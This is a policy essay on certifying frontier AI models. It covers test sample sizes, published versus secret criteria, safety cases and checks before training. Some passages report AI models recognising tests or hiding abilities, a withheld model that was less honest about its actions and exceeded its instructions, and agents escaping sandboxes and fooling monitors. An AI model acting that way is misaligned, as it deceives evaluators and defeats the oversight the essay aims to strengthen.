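The schemes described so far differ in what they examine, who sets the pass mark and how much a developer knows in advance. Most of the training effects in the table are inferences, since the schemes are new or still proposals. Some indirect evidence supports the entry for China, although researchers could not separate the test's influence from that of the country's content law.

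| Scheme | What it examines | Pass mark | What is public | Consequence | Likely effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developer's procedure, including its own tests of each model | Developer chooses | The duties; reports go to the AI Office | Possible fines and restrictions after release | Small; developers can train towards tests they chose |
| California and Illinois laws | Developer's conduct, with yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | None for the model | Frameworks and transparency reports | In California, penalties for broken promises | Small; more effect on the wording of promises |
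| Anthropic's framework of June 2026 | Developer's risk report and models | "Significant risk" | System cards, redacted reports and reviews | Fines or a bar on further releases | Towards added safeguards and evidence that persuades evaluators |
| OpenAI's proposal for government evaluation | Finished model | None | Findings and the developer's response | No power to block | Modest; depends on publicity and liability |
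| China's national standard | Finished model and training data | Published percentages | Topics and pass marks; developer writes the questions | Supports the filing before launch | Towards refusals and official answers on listed subjects |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Model's hacking ability | Classified | Neither tasks nor threshold | Voluntary early access for the government | Small while voluntary |
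| Gottheimer's bill | Finished model | Compliance with the NSA's recommendations | Subjects of the review | Wait of 30 to 60 days, then conditional release | Towards fixes the NSA names, or towards avoiding coverage |
| Hassabis's standards body | Finished model | Not yet specified | Much of the test at first, less later | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Overfitting at first, broader improvement once questions are held out |

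Gottheimer and Hassabis would make release depend on tests of the finished model, so their plans rely heavily on what such tests can show.

### What a clean result can show

Suppose a model mishandles a proportion d of the requests it meets in use, and an examiner draws n of those requests independently. The probability that the model handles all of them correctly is (1 − d)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below d, the examiner needs enough clean trials to bring that probability down to 5 percent:

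n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − d) ≈ 3/d

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below one in 100 requires 299 trials without a failure. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 requires 2,995, and below one in a million requires about 3 million.

Passing a test that allows some failures is weaker evidence than passing one of the same size that allows none. In the smallest version of China's refusal test, a model can answer 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse and still pass. At the same level of confidence, its true failure rate could be as high as 7.6 percent.

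A test that allows no failures will reject some good models. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests is ten times better than a one-in-1,000 standard requires, but it still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. Letting developers retake the test would help such a model pass, but it would also help weaker ones. A model with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 has a 5 percent chance of passing on a single attempt and a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

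The trials must also be independent. If the examiner writes 300 requests and rewords each one ten times, and the model responds the same way to all ten wordings, the 3,000 trials count as only about 300. And the result holds only for use that resembles the test. An attacker keeps trying until something works, rather than drawing requests at random. If a model fails one time in 1,000, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

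### Choosing a failure rate, then verifying it

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose splitting certification into a political decision and a technical one. First, a public authority sets the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. They compare this to setting a speed limit, which implicitly means accepting some deaths in exchange for mobility. Second, a statistical test checks whether the system meets that rate, without access to its weights. The system must pass again after a material update.

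The first step would improve on most of the schemes in the table. A developer that chooses its own threshold can choose one its model already meets, and an evaluator who judges "significant risk" may never say what level of risk counts as significant. With a published rate, outsiders could object to it before anyone knew which models would pass.

The second step is much less ready for frontier models. The method was built for classifiers, such as a car's software for recognising pedestrians. The tester takes a photograph, makes many slightly altered copies with glare or noise, and records the software's confidence score for the most plausible wrong answer on each copy. If those scores follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, the tester can estimate how often the software would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the sample. The tester repeats this for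 many photographs, averages the results, and adds a margin of error using Hoeffding's inequality.

That margin becomes a problem when the acceptable failure rate is very low. Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with an emergency braking system held to aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours of operation. Reducing Hoeffding's margin to one in a billion with 99 percent confidence would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs (ln 100 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸)). At a million photographs a second, that would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and describe the braking example as a proof of concept.

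When researchers added random typing errors to text, language models' confidence scores often did not follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer held. In one comparison, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact figures. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but an error of that size is larger than a failure rate of one in 1,000 (0.1%). The method also does not cover deliberate attacks, which are central to the risk of misuse.

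### Ten kinds of failure, four of them published

The sample-size formula assumes a fixed model, but publishing the criteria also changes how the developer spends its effort before the test. Suppose a model can fail in ten equally important ways, each at a rate of 10 percent. The developer has ten units of effort, and each unit spent on one type of failure halves the rate of that failure. The authority tests only four types and announces which ones.

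| How the developer spends its effort | Four tested types | Six other types | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Evenly across all ten types | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| On the four tested types | 1.8% | 10% | 6.7% |

A developer that wants the best score puts two and a half units of effort into each tested type. Its model becomes safer than it would be with no effort, but less safe than if the developer had spread the same effort evenly. The measured failure rate is 1.8 percent, while the true average is nearly four times as high.

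The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in a 1991 paper on workers who divide their effort among several tasks. When an employer can measure only some of the tasks, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the rest, and a fixed wage may work better. An AI authority could likewise treat a partial test as one piece of evidence instead of making release depend on the score. But a fixed wage works only if the worker has some other reason to do the unmeasured tasks. A developer with no such reason might make no effort at all, which is the worst outcome in the table.

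Random selection offers another solution. Suppose the authority names all ten types and draws four of them after training ends. The developer's expected score equals its true average, so it does best by spreading its effort evenly. If it concentrates on four types instead, the chance that the authority draws exactly those four is one in 210. With a pass mark of 5 percent, averaged over the types drawn, a developer that spreads its effort evenly always passes if the test measures the rates exactly. One that concentrates on four types passes only 12 percent of the time, when at least three of them are drawn.

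The authority can undermine this by setting the pass mark too strictly. If it lowers the mark to 4 percent, the even spread always fails, while the bet still passes 12 percent of the time. A developer who bets and is allowed five attempts, each with a fresh draw, would have a 47 percent chance of passing at least once. A strict mark combined with unlimited attempts would therefore reward betting.

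AI training may not fit the example, because training against one type of failure can affect others. If work on the four published types also brought the other six down to about 7.2 percent, the true average would be 5 percent. Concentrated training would then do as well as the evenly spread training in the table, though evenly spread training would presumably benefit from the same effect. Training can also make untested behaviour worse, as when a model taught to refuse one subject starts refusing related ones. An authority can find out which has happened only by testing some types it did not announce.

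### What approval regulation depends on

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto. A company must produce test results, and the regulator uses them to decide whether the company may go ahead. The testing requirement and the veto strengthen each other. The regulator usually demands more evidence than the company would otherwise have gathered, so the company tests more. The company also has reason to keep the regulator's trust, because it will need approval for its next product.

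Drug companies have been slower to deliver evidence once their products are on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had met only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Some of those studies may have needed more time, but approving AI models quickly and relying on developers to keep testing them afterwards risks a similar shortfall.

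Approval works for drugs partly because regulators can identify the product, the company and the tests, and know which harms to look for. A drug is a particular molecule, but a customer can fine-tune an AI model or connect it to new tools, and it is hard to say when the result counts as a new product. Doctors can detect liver damage and estimate how often a drug causes it, but frontier AI has no comparable measures of risk. Even established tests can miss a danger. Before 2008, for example, financial stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

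Some of these objections look weaker at the end of 2026. Frontier training still needs large data centres, Khan counts only about five developers at the frontier, and the EU and California already require developers to document their tests. But foreign models with downloadable weights are still hard to control, and the measurement problem has probably grown because newer models more often detect that they are being tested.

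Carpenter and Ezell accept that approval of frontier AI may be possible. American drug regulation began in 1906 with a power to remove products from sale. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as clinical trials and statistics improved and crises created pressure for reform. They think lighter AI rules might allow similar learning, but recognise that waiting is dangerous because the worst accidents could leave little opportunity to apply the lesson.

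*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that American courts would probably accept such a system. Mark and Scher think the constitutional right to free speech likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that licensing with proper procedural safeguards would survive even if the right protected more. Congress would have to pass a new law first. They are more concerned about speed, because an agency that takes years to write a rule could finish it after the models it was meant for have disappeared.

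### Can anyone certify a system that keeps changing?

Jeffrey Depp of the Committee for Justice, an advocacy group, opposes licensing altogether. In *Certified Uncertain*, he argues that no finite test can establish how an evolving AI system will behave with every user, tool and task, and that governments should therefore not require systems to pass a test before release.

His first premise is correct. Even 3 million clean trials leave room for a failure rate of nearly one in a million, and they don't measure how a model handles requests unlike those in the sample. Models also change, and people put them to new uses. A certificate can address some of this if it covers one version for stated uses and lapses after a major change.

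The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone, because a test can be worth requiring even if it proves nothing with certainty. Clinical trials cannot show that a drug is safe for every patient, and Depp himself describes FDA approval as a way of managing uncertainty. A test is worth requiring if it keeps enough dangerous models off the market to justify the delay and the useful models it wrongly stops. Nobody has good figures for these benefits or drawbacks in AI.

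Depp's argument about incentives is stronger. Like Khan, he warns that fixed costs favour large developers. He adds that buyers and juries may treat a certificate as a government guarantee, and that it may shield the developer from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the US Supreme Court barred claims against the design of a medical device because the FDA had approved it. Legislators can withhold this protection, as California's did when they dropped immunity from SB 813.

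Depp would replace licences with evidence that developers publish for customers, auditors and insurers to challenge. This suits harms to customers, such as a hospital whose software misreads a scan. It works less well for the victims of an engineered disease, who never bought the model. Insurers would also struggle to price a risk with no record of claims.

According to FDA guidance on drug manufacturing, quality has to be built into a product because testing cannot put it there. Inspecting a sample of finished pills will miss many faults, so manufacturers must show that they control the whole process. But the FDA also requires clinical trials, so the drug example supports examining both the process and the product.

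### How a safety case works

The evidence Depp has in mind would be an assurance case. Its counterpart in safety engineering is the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer makes a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supplies evidence for each. A reviewer then looks for the weakest step in the argument.

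Suppose a developer claims that its programming agent will almost never steal data from a customer. The developer argues that the agent attempts this in at most one task in 1,000, that the closed environment stops all but one in 100 attempts, and that a monitor misses at most one in 50 of those that get through. Multiplying the three rates gives one theft in 5 million tasks. Testing that figure directly would take about 15 million clean trials, while testing the three parts separately would take about 3,400.

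The saving depends on the parts failing independently. If every agent capable of escaping the environment can also fool the monitor, the monitor adds no protection, and the rate rises from one in 5 million to one in 100,000. The reviewer should therefore ask whether the developer tested the monitor on escape attempts that had succeeded, or only on ones the environment would have stopped anyway.

A safety case gives the developer no fixed list of questions to train on, and it can cover security and staffing as well as the model. But the developer writes the argument, so even a persuasive case may leave out a hazard that nobody at the company thought of or that someone chose not to mention. Reviewers need expertise and access to notice what is missing, and they can't compare two safety cases as easily as two test scores.

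### Moving the gate before release

*Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that a check at release comes too late. A dangerous model can leak or be stolen before anyone deploys it, and it may hide its abilities during tests. Dangerous abilities may also appear only after release, when users add tools or fine-tune the model. Researchers have removed a model's safety training for as little as $200.

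These reasons support different measures. Theft and risky internal use justify an earlier check, because both can happen before release. Changes after release justify continued monitoring and limits on who can obtain the weights. A check before training would do little about them, because nobody can predict every tool that users will add. Evasion of tests only partly supports an earlier check. OpenAI's o3 produced more frequent remarks about being tested as its training went on, so evaluators might get more natural behaviour from an early checkpoint. But that checkpoint is less capable, and its good behaviour is weak evidence of how the later model will behave.

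An authority that decides before training also has less to examine. It can inspect the data centre, the monitoring and the developer's plans, but it can only predict what the model will do, so it will sometimes stop harmless projects and approve dangerous ones. Checks at intervals during training reduce this problem but add delay.

OpenAI has moved some of its checks earlier. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach the "High" capability level. At the next level, "Critical", it requires them during development, whether or not the company plans a release. In August 2026, the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it ran smaller experiments to gather evidence of alignment, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also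 expanded its monitoring of models that use tools, which added an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the Californian and European rules, covers models the company has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, and only for the risk that they evade oversight. The company's own policy covers earlier stages of development than this document does.

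### OpenAI's plan for safety cases during training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documents would be safety cases, but the company calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigor of safety cases for aircraft or nuclear power will be hard.

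Under the training safety principles OpenAI has proposed, several senior managers, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case for each training run, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time.

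The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical guidelines, which cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. Under these guidelines, developers should keep tamper-proof records of what their agents do. They should also track how often a model recognises tests and set limits that would block the run if exceeded. The last rule could backfire if developers trained a model to stay below the limit, because the model might learn to stop mentioning its suspicions. Comparing the model's behaviour in tests and in real use would be a safer basis for deciding whether to block the run.

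OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that safety cases had become part of the company's procedure by November. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from sandboxed research to staff use, and another before it goes to customers.

OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes withhold a model. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go beyond its instructions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI hoped to give the same base model more reinforcement learning and use it for later releases. That is a sensible way to repair a model, but the failed tests then guide the next round of training, so the next candidate needs new tests if its results are to be equally strong evidence.

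Mowshowitz thinks fully adopting the safety-case plan would be a large improvement on developers' current practice, though he isn't sure it would be enough. The plan's main gap is its lack of outside authority. Everyone with a veto works for the company, so a competitor's lead could put pressure on all of them at once. OpenAI has separately asked for binding rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do.

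On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, as A News reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first limit would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Common limits would let a cautious company slow down without losing ground to its rivals.

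OpenAI's proposal would set limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is available throughout pretraining. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer just short of a limit could therefore improve its model's reasoning and make it more capable without crossing the limit. The proposal would combine perplexity with other evaluations, which could detect such gains, but it leaves open who would enforce the limits.

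### Public criteria with secret questions

An authority can make a test partly open by publishing the full list of failures it cares about, the acceptable rate for each and the marking rules, while keeping the questions secret. In the ten-type example, developers spread their effort if the authority publishes the complete list and draws from it at random, but neglect six types if it announces the other four. Critics could also argue about the list and the rates without seeing the questions. For dangerous abilities, the authority could publish the threshold, keep the tasks secret, and give developers few attempts and only a brief result.

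Showing that each of ten failure rates is below one in 100 takes almost 3,000 fresh questions and no failures. Testing only four types, drawn at random, cuts the number to about 1,200 for each examination, but the authority then gets no direct evidence about the other six types in that model. The authority should also reserve some questions for failures that are not on the list, because developers have no reason to work on dangers that neither they nor the authority have named.

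Secret questions work best when the authority can also inspect the developer's training records, because the sample-size formula assumes that the developer has neither seen the questions nor submitted the version that happened to score best out of many. The authority could therefore examine a developer with a good process record more quickly, but should not exempt it, since the FDA's precertification pilot found that appraising a company could not replace reviews of its riskier products.

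Safety cases and secret tests could also be used to check each other. The developer would have to predict the test results in advance, much as Salvador proposes that developers predict a model's abilities before training. If the safety case predicts that the model will refuse 99 percent of dangerous requests and the secret test finds 90 percent, the authority knows that the developer misunderstands its own model. It then has reason to doubt the developer's claims that cannot be tested. The developer would not benefit from predicting a low score as a precaution, because the authority could demand stronger safeguards to match the prediction.

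A published failure rate is a prediction that people can check after release. If an authority certifies a rate below one in a million and customers send the model 10 million requests a day, it should average fewer than ten failures a day. If monitoring finds 40 a day for a week, either the certificate was wrong or people are using the model differently. This check works only for failures that someone recognises, so it would miss an apparently innocent answer that helps with a weapon months later.
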